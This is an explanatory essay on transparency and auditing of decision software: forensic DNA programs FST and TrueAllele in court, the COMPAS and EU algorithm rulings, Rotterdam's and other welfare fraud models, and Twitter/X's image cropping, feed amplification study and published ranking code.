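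Suppose a gun carries DNA from its owner and one other person. At one locus the owner has alleles 12 and 14, the suspect has 16 and 17, and the sample shows all four. If the other person was the suspect, the laboratory should see this result, so its probability is 1. If the other person was a stranger, the stranger must also have 16 and 17. If these make up 10% and 5% of the alleles in the population, the chance of that is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01, where the 2 is there because either allele could have come from either parent. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. Programs multiply the ratios for separate loci, so three loci like this one would give a ratio of a million.

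Cases with missing data are harder. Suppose the sample shows 12, 14 and 16 but not 17. The suspect may have nothing to do with the gun, or his second allele may have failed to register, which analysts call drop-out. If the program assumes that each of the second person's alleles has a 10% chance of dropping out, while the owner's always register, the chance of this result if the suspect contributed is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If 12 and 14 each make up 20% of the population's alleles, adding up all the strangers who could have produced the result also gives about 0.09. The ratio is then about 1, and the locus is worthless as evidence. If only the assumed drop-out rate changes, to 30%, the same sample gives figures of 0.21 and 0.086, and the ratio is 2.4 in the prosecution's favour.

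### From official approval to a court order

The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed FST and tested it on more than 400 DNA mixtures whose contributors it knew. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (2022), a ruling in a murder case that relied on FST, summarises a laboratory official's account of what happened next. A state panel of scientists recommended approval in October 2010. Soon after FST went into use in 2011, the laboratory took it offline because it had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible.

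After programmers changed the code, the laboratory ran what it called a performance check and resumed casework by July. It did not repeat the validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the program. The laboratory estimated that it used FST in about 1,350 cases over the next five and a half years, including samples from about 50 other jurisdictions. When defence lawyers asked for the code, the laboratory refused, saying it was proprietary.

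In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in *U.S. v. Johnson* that the code was relevant to whether FST evidence was admissible, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Police had found two guns in an apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying, and FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for his DNA on one and 66 million on the other. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes the first figure as "156 times more likely than not", which is a common misreading. If 10,000 other people were each as likely as Johnson, before the test, to have left the DNA, a ratio of 156 would put the probability that it was his at 156/10,156, or about 1.5%.

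Caproni gave the defence the code under a protective order that barred lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing it. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a private forensics firm, reviewed it for Johnson. He found a function that could discard data helpful to a defendant and that contradicted the method the laboratory had described in sworn testimony and journal articles. The public version of his affidavit was partly redacted but included his view that the software's correctness "should be seriously questioned". Other people whom FST had implicated could read that he had doubts, but not his full reasons.

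In September 2017, ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order, and she did so the following month. The laboratory did not oppose the motion. Its lawyer wrote that the laboratory stood behind the science in FST and that the redactions had worsened public misunderstanding of the code.

### How much the hidden function mattered

At each locus, the function added up the population frequencies of the alleles found in the sample. If the total was 97% or more in any of four reference populations, the program dropped the locus from its calculation without telling the analyst. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues conclude in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that the laboratory added the function in the 2011 repair. Almost anyone's DNA fits the sample at such a locus, so a match there can do little to incriminate a suspect. But the locus could help to clear a suspect who has a rare allele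 that the sample doesn't show.

In 2019 Matthews and colleagues published the first measurements of the function's effect. They ran FST with the function on and off, using the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The function removed data from 104 of them (23.7%). When they compared the mixtures with the people who had contributed to them, 36 of 1,245 results (2.9%) moved to a different category on the laboratory's verbal scale, which runs from "limited" to "very strong" support. Three contributors went from included to excluded, and one went from excluded to included.

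They then took 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed, making 28,000 comparisons:

| FST's result for a non-contributor | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| Supports exclusion | 27,976 | 27,977 |
| Inconclusive | 1 | 0 |
| Limited support for inclusion | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate support | 4 | 7 |
| Strong support | 0 | 1 |
| Very strong support | 1 | 1 |

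Matthews and colleagues emphasise that the function skewed ratios upwards for people who had not contributed. But most of those ratios were so far below 1 that a jury would have heard the same conclusion with the function off. FST wrongly included 23 people with the function on and 23 with it off. Turning it on changed the result from exclusion to inclusion for a few people, and from inclusion to exclusion for about as many. The false inclusions tended to be stronger with the function on, when nine were above "limited", compared with five when it was off.

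Matthews and colleagues also note that their rate of false inclusions, 0.08%, was higher than the 0.03% in the laboratory's study. The function probably doesn't explain this, since the rate was also 0.08% without it. They chose mixtures that triggered the function, and these may be harder to interpret.

The team was not neutral, since it included Adams and two lawyers from public defender organisations. Nobody has released the earlier code, so the team had to imitate the original program by switching the function off. But the code the team tested is public, and a sceptic can run it.

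In 2017, one of the laboratory's officials swore that the change had not affected FST's methodology and so had not needed fresh approval, and the laboratory dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic. The state's scientific panel reviewed more than 1,700 pages of documents and agreed that FST had not needed revalidation. The later tests support the laboratory on the size of the effect, but they do not justify its decision to tell nobody about the change. The change affected almost a quarter of the laboratory's own test samples, which the laboratory could have discovered by rerunning them.

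### Why New York replaced FST

The dates don't support what New Jersey judges wrote in 2021, that the code review had shown FST to be unreliable and that the program "had to be eliminated". In September 2016, a year before the code became public, the laboratory told its customers that it would adopt new technology in 2017. Its witness in the Rochat case explained that the FBI had increased the number of loci required for its national DNA database, so the laboratory needed a new testing kit. With the kit it adopted STRmix, a commercial program that does the same job as FST. In 2018 the laboratory was still using FST on old cases processed with the previous kit, which it probably would not have done if the review had persuaded it that the program was broken.

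The laboratory could presumably have adapted FST to the new kit, so the FBI's change doesn't fully explain the decision. Caproni's order came two months before the letter to customers, so the prospect of scrutiny may have made a commercial program more attractive, though no public evidence shows that it did.

The review had a clearer effect in court. In the Rochat case, FST had calculated that a DNA mixture from a sink in a condominium the defendant used was 71.2 million times more probable if the victim had contributed to it. The New Jersey Appellate Division ruled that the state had not shown FST to be generally accepted among scientists, because nobody outside the New York laboratory had used or examined it before the litigation over its code. The judges also rejected the laboratory's method for testing tiny amounts of DNA and reversed the murder conviction. Other courts have been more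 lenient. In 2020, a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit FST evidence.

### TrueAllele and the Pickett ruling

TrueAllele is a commercial program for the same task, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Prosecutors in Jersey City used it to link Corey Pickett to DNA on a revolver after a fatal shooting in 2017. His lawyers asked for the source code and the records of its development and faults. They too hired Adams as their expert.

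The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) sets out the terms that Cybergenetics offered. The expert could read the code on a computer supplied by the company, under supervision and on video, and could take notes only by hand. He could not run the code. He would have to accept automatic liability of $1 million if the material leaked, even through negligence. The company at first also wanted to keep his notes, but dropped that demand. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He gave the estimate to show that reviewing the code was pointless, but the judges concluded from it that the company's offer of access was useless.

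Perlin argued that nobody needed the code to judge whether the program worked. Cybergenetics had published its method and let outsiders test the software online, and 36 validation studies supported it. Eighteen courts had already refused to order a review of the code.

The studies did not persuade the judges. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method, and the earlier court decisions had mostly relied on Perlin's testimony and on one another. Upturn, a civil rights organisation that filed a brief, added that the version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than every study. This matters because software can change after validation, as FST did when its hidden function was added.

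The judges also reasoned that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, unlike a breathalyser reading, which a blood test can confirm. This is correct for a single ratio, but a laboratory can test a program's ratios collectively by using mixtures of known origin. If the ratios are right, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, because results that produce such ratios must be at least 1,000 times rarer for non-contributors than for contributors. In the FST test, one non-contributor in 28,000 scored that high. Checking a ratio of 66 million in the same way would take far more comparisons than any of these studies made, so for the highest ratios a court has to trust the model and the code.

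The appeal judges ordered access under a protective order and left its details to the trial judge. They said that requiring handwritten notes and automatic million-dollar damages was excessive, and noted that a standard order for patent disputes in northern California includes no such liability. Other defendants would have to show a "particularized need" for the code. The judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert evidence; how specific the request is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything unusual about the case.

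As part of their reasoning, the judges cited errors in STRmix as proof of the value of code review, but they conceded later in the same opinion that testing had found those errors first. Within two weeks, the program's developer published a rebuttal denying that code review had found any of them (STRmix, 2021). The prosecutor asked the judges to reconsider on similar grounds (Cybergenetics, *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration*, 2021). FST is a better example for the judges' argument, though rerunning its validation study would probably have exposed the problem too.

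### What has happened since Pickett

The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that reviewers of TrueAllele's code, at first limited to pen and paper, had won an electronic copy they could run. This greatly improved their access, but access under a protective order doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what they find.

In its 2021 draft review of DNA mixture interpretation, NIST concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were, including the software. Even with the source code, outsiders would need the results of laboratories' tests on known mixtures, sorted by features such as the number of contributors and the amount of DNA, to tell whether a program works on samples like the one in a given case.

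Courts have not generally rejected such software. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), a New Jersey Superior Court trial judge refused to exclude evidence from two versions of STRmix.

The New Jersey Supreme Court has since applied the Pickett test to face recognition. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), police had searched a database with a suspect's Instagram photograph, and in one search the defendant ranked eighth among ten possible matches. The court ordered prosecutors to identify the software and disclose the photograph, the matches and any available error rates. It reversed an order to hand over the source code because nobody had yet shown a need for it, and the defence lawyer had said he was not sure it would help. This seems sensible, since the other possible matches may be far more useful to the defence than the code.

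### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Vienna

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted much more secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Before sending Eric Loomis to prison, a judge consulted his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The vendor treated the program's weights as a trade secret, and neither Loomis nor the court saw them. The justices upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score. They barred judges from treating a score as decisive and required reports containing one to carry a written warning about its limits, including the secrecy. But a defendant who can check only the inputs can't discover a fault in the calculation, such as the one Adams found in FST.

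European courts have been less willing to let companies keep their algorithms secret. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not verify how it worked. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

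The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against her rights and decides how much she may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

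Under this procedure, the company can no longer decide for itself what is secret, as it could under Loomis. But the person gets less than under Pickett, because her own expert may never examine the program and she depends on the authority to notice any errors in the company's account. An authority that received only the New York laboratory's published description of FST would have missed the hidden function, because the description left it out.

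## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model: the city auditor and the journalists

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine-learning model to help it choose which of them to investigate for fraud. The city's auditor warned in 2021 that the model might produce biased results. In 2023 journalists who had obtained a working copy of the model measured how its scores differed between groups.

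### How the model ranked people

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model with the city, which took over development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the version that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021. The city had trained it on data about people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The model used patterns in that data to give everyone on welfare a score from 0 to 1.

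Each year the city ranked all recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of those at the top. It also investigated people chosen at random or by category, such as all the men in one postcode. Some people only had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood and Dutch language skills. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), an article that Lighthouse produced with WIRED, 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments. The model recorded only whether a caseworker had made a general comment, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used to calculate a fraud score.

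The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions leading to a number. The training program built the trees one after another, each to correct errors left by the earlier ones, and the score combined all 500 numbers. A tree can use questions about children for women and questions about finances for men, so being male may raise one person's score and lower another's. Even a reviewer with white-box access has to run such a model to find out how much each input matters.

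The training data had serious faults. About half of the 12,707 people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of the recipients the city had investigated at random. The "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes, and the city said that many breaches came from a reporting process that recipients did not understand. Only 52 people were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other input, and the youngest people scored highest. Some of the cases had begun with anonymous tips, so the scores may partly reflect which people get reported by their neighbours.

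### The auditor's warning

In April 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report on the city's use of algorithms that took the fraud model as an example. The report mainly criticises the city's management. The city had no full list of its algorithms, nobody with overall responsibility for them and no guidelines for evaluating them. The auditor could not trace what choices the city had made on ethical questions when developing the fraud model. Welfare recipients had no way to learn what part the model had played when the city called them in. In a letter to the city's councillors, FNV en Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, said the auditor had found no documentation at all of how the model worked.

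The auditor described low literacy as a proxy, meaning an input that can stand in for another characteristic, such as a migrant background. It concluded that the model might therefore give biased results and that the city had not done enough to prevent them. Its summary did not measure bias, so councillors could not tell from it how large any bias was or whom it affected most.

The city accepted all six of the auditor's recommendations. In July 2021 three consultants, Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff, proposed new rules for the city's algorithms in *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam*. Staff would ask whether each algorithm was impossible to explain fully and briefly to an average resident, whether the city acted on its results without a human check, and whether it could conceivably lead the city to treat someone unjustly. If the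 answer to any of these questions was yes or doubtful, the city would have to write an assessment of the risks and safeguards and enter it in a register. A first version of the register was on the city's website by March 2022, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

The city also suspended the model, in mid-2021 according to Lighthouse Reports and in late 2021 according to the Pulitzer Center text. That text links the decision to the audit, which it wrongly attributes to a national body. The city told Lighthouse that its own tests had found bias it could not remove. Both explanations may be true. The city had found that some groups were over-represented among the highest scores and had changed the inputs four times before giving up.

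The city's staff had therefore found the bias before any journalist did, but the public had no way of knowing. In 2021 Richard Moti, a Rotterdam politician, still insisted there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the model.

### How the reporters got the model

The reporters made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city first sent the source code, the list of inputs, its evaluations of the model and a handbook for its data scientists. It agreed to hand over the trained model in autumn 2022, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation and with a court case in prospect.

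Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web file with a chart of each input. The reporters found the real records behind the charts in the file's code, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that "this should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the reporters decided to keep the records under restricted access and delete them after publication. Other reporters can't rely on such a mistake. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most local governments share less than Rotterdam intended to share.

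The reporters published their methods and results, along with synthetic records that let others repeat the tests. The synthetic records mostly gave similar results to the real ones, but they could hide a disparity, a weakness that Zaccour and colleagues also found in other synthetic data. Women were more likely than men to get a high-risk score in the real records but slightly less likely in the synthetic ones.

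### Changing one trait at a time

The reporters first scored the real people in the training data and compared groups, such as women and men. A gap between women and men could have a cause other than sex, such as women being younger on average. So the reporters also made two copies of the data, set everyone to female in one and male in the other, left nearly everything else unchanged, and ran both through the model. Any difference in the scores then had to come from sex. They counted a score as high-risk if it was above the cutoff for the top 10% of the training data, the same share the city used.

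Among the real people, parents were about twice as likely as others to get a high-risk score. In the second comparison, where the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing unrelated to parenthood, parents were over-represented by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from things that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's among the real people, and this gap grew to almost 0.02 when only sex changed. Overall, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score.

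Language mattered more. When the reporters set all the measures of Dutch proficiency to poor instead of good, people were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score. The model had no input for ethnicity, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk based on language. Changing only age raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

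To show the combined effect of traits, the WIRED article starts with the profile of a typical 30-year-old man and changes it step by step into that of "Sara", a hypothetical single mother. Anyone above position 27,000 on the list of 30,000 was at risk of investigation.

| Change to the profile | Places closer to investigation | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man, aged 30 | – | 16,815 |
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
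| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

These positions are estimates, because the reporters did not have the city's actual list. They generated 30,000 random scores from a bell curve, using the average and spread the city had given them. Near the middle of a bell curve, thousands of people have almost the same score, so a small increase in score moves someone past many of them. The table follows only one starting profile, and the same changes might count for more or less for another man. The averages across thousands of people are better evidence of how the model treated women and parents.

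Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the categories the model used would have revealed its biases before the city ran it. The auditor had reasoned similarly about literacy. But a list of inputs doesn't show how much each one affects the score, and it doesn't always show in which direction. Someone who saw native language on the list might have guessed that Turkish speakers would get high scores, but in the reporters' tests they were under-represented in the high-risk group.

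### How accurate the ranking was

The city had tested an early version in a 2017 pilot, in which investigators checked 151 people with high scores and a randomly chosen control group. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report by the project team, counts a "hit" whenever the city stopped a benefit or demanded money back. The hit rate was about 40% in the high-scoring group and 30% in the control group. The city stopped the benefits of 22% of the first group and 9% of the second, a difference the team thought was unlikely to be due to chance. The team estimated that wider use could save about €2 million a year.

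The auditor later complained that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city had tried to do so for this model, but the team admitted that it had too few cases to show that the model worked better than the profiles the city had used before.

Later internal documents, which the reporters obtained, describe the model as 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means 50% more investigations find a breach, and 21% of recipients have broken a rule, then about 32 of every 100 investigations would find one, compared with 21 under random selection. The other 68 people would be investigated for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, looked at the city's graph of the model's performance and called it "essentially random guessing". Taken literally, that is too harsh for a model that beats chance by half, but the gain was small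 for a system that could lead to a search of someone's home.

### What the reporters still lacked

The city withheld the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels, so the reporters could show that women scored higher than men, but not whether women broke the rules more often. With the labels, they could have compared women and men with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with Black and white patients. If a smaller share of the women than of the men had broken a rule, the model was overstating women's risk. Even if the shares were equal, people could still object to the use of sex at all.

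Even the labels might not have settled the question, because past investigations had concentrated on some groups. The fairest test would use only people the city had picked at random, regardless of their score. The training data included such people, but the reporters did not know which they were, and the city declined to explain in detail how it had selected its cases. Only the city could run this test, which would give the strongest evidence for or against its model.

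The city retrained the model every year, and the reporters also had only the last version. About 70% of that version's inputs were in the 2017–2018 version too, so the earlier models probably had some of the same faults.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have trouble reading. The city no longer used the model it had opened to the reporters. It said it was working on a replacement that would be transparent and easy to explain, but declined to share the details.

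Rotterdam suspended the system in 2021, before the Lighthouse report was published. The audit and the city's own tests are more likely causes than the journalists' investigation, though the reporters had probably begun asking for records by then. The investigation still sometimes gets credit for ending the system, and Van Schie and colleagues write that the city discontinued it in 2023 after the Lighthouse report. The auditor has since looked at the city's algorithms again, at the council's request, and its second report was considerably milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

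### Amsterdam opens its model and Sweden refuses

According to the newspaper Trouw, Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating earlier Dutch scandals in which biased algorithms had harmed innocent people. Its model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that seemed to need a closer look, and used 15 data points, compared with Rotterdam's 315. The city invited outside reviewers while it was still building and piloting the model.

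The City of Amsterdam also described Smart Check in a public register before the pilot ended. It wrote that, in its analysis, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age and nationality. It added that the model was better than staff at judging which applications deserved investigation.

The pilot, which used real applications, did not confirm this. The city found that Smart Check was still not fair or effective enough, and dropped it. Reviewers who had seen only the earlier tests would have had good reason to approve it.

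In 2025 Trouw, Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review published their own analysis of Amsterdam's model. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had given them several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. In Rotterdam the reporters had obtained real records only by accident. Amsterdam's disclosures let outsiders examine the failure of a model that the city had never put into full use.

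Sweden's social insurance agency refused to disclose the model it used to flag people for benefit fraud investigations. Reporters from Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet turned to an oversight body, the Inspectorate for Social Insurance, which held data on the people the model had selected and on what investigators had found. In November 2024 they reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

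The Swedish reporters had outcome data but no model, the reverse of the situation in Rotterdam. They could compare the model's selections with the results of the investigations, but could not change one trait and rerun the model to find out what had caused a disparity. The comparison was enough to prompt the country's data protection authority to intervene from June 2025. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the welfare agency has since stopped using the model.

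### The SyRI judgment

A government that refuses to explain its system can also lose in court even if nobody proves the system is biased. System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from several Dutch public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. When civil society groups challenged it, the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection.

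In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that it could not check the state's account of what SyRI did without this information. It ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the European Convention on Human Rights because it did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and respecting private life. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten also conclude from the judgment that people must be able to contest how an algorithm assesses them, and that such systems can discriminate even if they use no data on ethnicity.

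The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anybody. They counted the missing evidence against the state, which had it and refused to disclose it. In the Loomis case in Wisconsin, by contrast, the vendor's secrecy had disadvantaged the defendant.

Rotterdam's mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped a SyRI investigation in two of the city's neighbourhoods in 2019 because he doubted it was lawful. The city kept using its own fraud model for about two more years.

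## Twitter and X: the feed studied from inside, in published code and from outside

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following year. Before the takeover, Twitter's staff measured whom its algorithms favoured. Since then, readers of its published code have learned what the company programs the feed to reward, and outside researchers have tested how the feed affects its users.

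### How Twitter cropped photographs

In September 2020 a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom's software had failed to recognise on a video call. Twitter's preview cropped the colleague out. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, describe how other users posted test pictures and answered each other with evidence and counter-evidence. Twitter said it had tested the crop for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues think those tests missed the problem because people used the crop in ways the company had not anticipated.

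Such posts could not show how often the crop favoured white people, because users had more reason to share striking results. One user ran 92 controlled trials with standard portraits, but that was too few to be conclusive.

Three Twitter employees then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). The cropping software scored each point in a picture by how likely people were to look at it, and placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. The team sorted 2,788 photographs of celebrities into four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared each pair of groups 10,000 times, each time joining one random photograph from each group side by side and recording which person had the highest-scoring point.

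The crop selected white women over Black men in 63.5% of 10,000 draws, compared with about 50% expected with no bias. It generally favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. The sampling error is only about one percentage point either way, but that figure doesn't account for the chance that the photographs were unusual. The draws reused the same ones, including only 213 of white women.

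The employees, unlike users, could see the scores behind each crop. When they scored each photograph alone and then compared the highest scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, so the team suspected that the model responded to contrast, which would make light skin stand out. The 92 trials, in which the crop favoured Black faces against a plain white background, fit this explanation. Yee and colleagues called it speculative and said it would not excuse the disparity.

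They also examined a complaint that the crop focused on women's bodies. Among 100 photographs of each sex, at most three crops missed the head, and those usually focused on something like the number on a sports shirt.

Yee and colleagues recommended dropping this kind of cropping altogether, based only partly on the percentages. They also argued that people should decide how their own pictures appear. They pointed out that two faces often have almost equal scores, but the software always picks the higher one, so a trivial difference decides what everyone sees.

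Twitter withdrew automatic cropping in 2021. Users had found the problem and supplied the audit's questions. The audit showed that the disparity was systematic, but far less one-sided than the users' examples might suggest. It also gave the company a reason to remove the feature instead of retraining the model. Outsiders can't tell whether the audit or the bad publicity influenced Twitter's managers more, but they could repeat the test because the audit team published its code.

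### A control group with no ranked feed

Outsiders could not have run Twitter's other well-known internal study. When the company began ranking its home feed by machine learning in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which had nearly two million accounts active each day, with a random 4% of accounts that got the ranked feed.

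They measured how much further a set of posts travelled in the ranked feed:

amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw the posts ÷ share of the control group who saw them) − 1

If 6% of the ranked group and 4% of the control group saw at least one post from a party, that party's amplification was 50%. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. In the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, the ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the feed amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the United Kingdom, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically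 significant.

The feed generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones in the same country. It amplified right-leaning American news sources slightly more than left-leaning ones, but the size of the difference depended on whose ratings of political bias the researchers used.

When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians one by one, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Individual results can differ from party results because a party's reach counts each reader once, however many of its politicians that reader sees. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people in the control group and 150 in an equally large ranked group, an amplification of 50% each. If both reach the same people in each group, the party's amplification is also 50%. But if they share all 100 readers in the control group and none in the ranked group,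 the party's reach grows from 100 to 300, an amplification of 200%. The party figures therefore don't show that the feed favoured a typical right-wing politician over a typical left-wing one.

The two groups were also not fully separate, because people in the control group saw posts shared by users with ranked feeds. This probably made the groups more alike and the estimates too low. Twitter had also used the experiment to improve its ranking over the years, so the system under study kept changing, partly in response to the experiment.

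An outsider could have recruited volunteers and compared their feeds, but only Twitter could assign accounts at random from the start and log what appeared on millions of screens. Volunteers would also have been hard to keep in a control group, because the newest-first setting in Twitter's phone apps switched back after a period of inactivity.

The study did not explain why the right had an advantage. The ranking models predicted which posts each user would like, repost or reply to, so right-wing parties may have posted in ways that drew more of these responses. Huszár and colleagues suggested that differences in the parties' strategies might be the reason and left the cause to later research.

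Twitter's staff did not get to do that research. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the company fired its algorithmic transparency team after the takeover. The two studies show that employees can publish findings that embarrass their employer, but only with its permission, which a new owner can withdraw. Outsiders could still rerun the cropping test, but they couldn't repeat the amplification study without Twitter's viewing records. They needed other methods to find out how the feed behaved under Musk.

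### What X published in 2023 and 2026

As Musk's alternative to an internal team, Twitter released part of the code behind For You, its ranked feed, on March 31, 2023. The program predicts the chance that a user will respond to a post in each of several ways, multiplies each chance by a weight, and adds up the results. Posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed. Twitter published the weights separately from the main code. Messing (2023) reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75.

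Readers could use the code to check specific rumours. Messing showed that an instruction some readers had thought pushed down posts about Ukraine belonged to Spaces, Twitter's audio chat product. Readers also found that Twitter kept separate statistics on Musk's posts and on those of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter soon deleted that code. A paid subscription, they learned, multiplied a post's score by two to four. Narayanan warned that this didn't mean two to four times as many readers, because the effect of a score on reach depends on how users respond.

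Readers of the published code could not find out why a particular post had reached a particular person, or whether the feed still amplified the right, because the answers depend on the trained model and user data, which Twitter did not release. It also left out most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules. Narayanan accepted that publishing the models would violate users' privacy, which limits any release of this kind. But Twitter was making outside research harder at the same time. Messing put the new price of its data at $500,000 a year, and researchers' access to X's data later became the subject of an EU decision.

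Musk had promised regular updates, but X did not keep the code current, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). In January 2026 he promised to publish the code for a new algorithm and to do so again every four weeks, PPC Land reported. X released the code on January 20. The new ranking model, Phoenix, is based on the design of Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. X (2026) called the Phoenix code "example code" in its release notes.

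In May, X added a small trained model that anyone could run. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale called it a toy but said it was useful for checking some of X's technical claims, such as that the model scores each post independently of the others it is scoring. Running it couldn't show which posts the full-sized model scores highest.

X released much more on August 13, including the weights, the filtering rules, and the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −58.8 for muting the author, and −234 for reporting the post.

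The weights apply to the predicted chance that one viewer will do something, such as like or report a post. X added a note the next day to correct readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X puts the average chance of a report at less than a thousandth of the chance of a like. If a viewer has a 3% chance of liking a post and a 0.003% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 to the score, about twice the 0.00003 × 234 = 0.007 that the possible report subtracts.

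| | March 2023 | January and May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the ranking formula | Published separately | Missing | Published |
| Trained ranking model | Missing | Small demonstration model, from May | Full model's parameters missing |
| Spam and safety filters | Mostly missing | Partly published | Published, with some cutoffs blanked out |
| Data about users | Missing | Missing | Synthetic data only |
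| Outside check that X runs this code | None | None | Promised |

The August release helps users better understand some disputes over "shadowbanning", or hiding someone's posts without telling them. Under the published rules, a label such as suspected spam can keep a post out of strangers' feeds while leaving it visible to the author's followers. X also began letting a random sample of users download the labels it had applied to their accounts and posts over the past month. These users can check a label against the rules, though they still rely on X to list every label.

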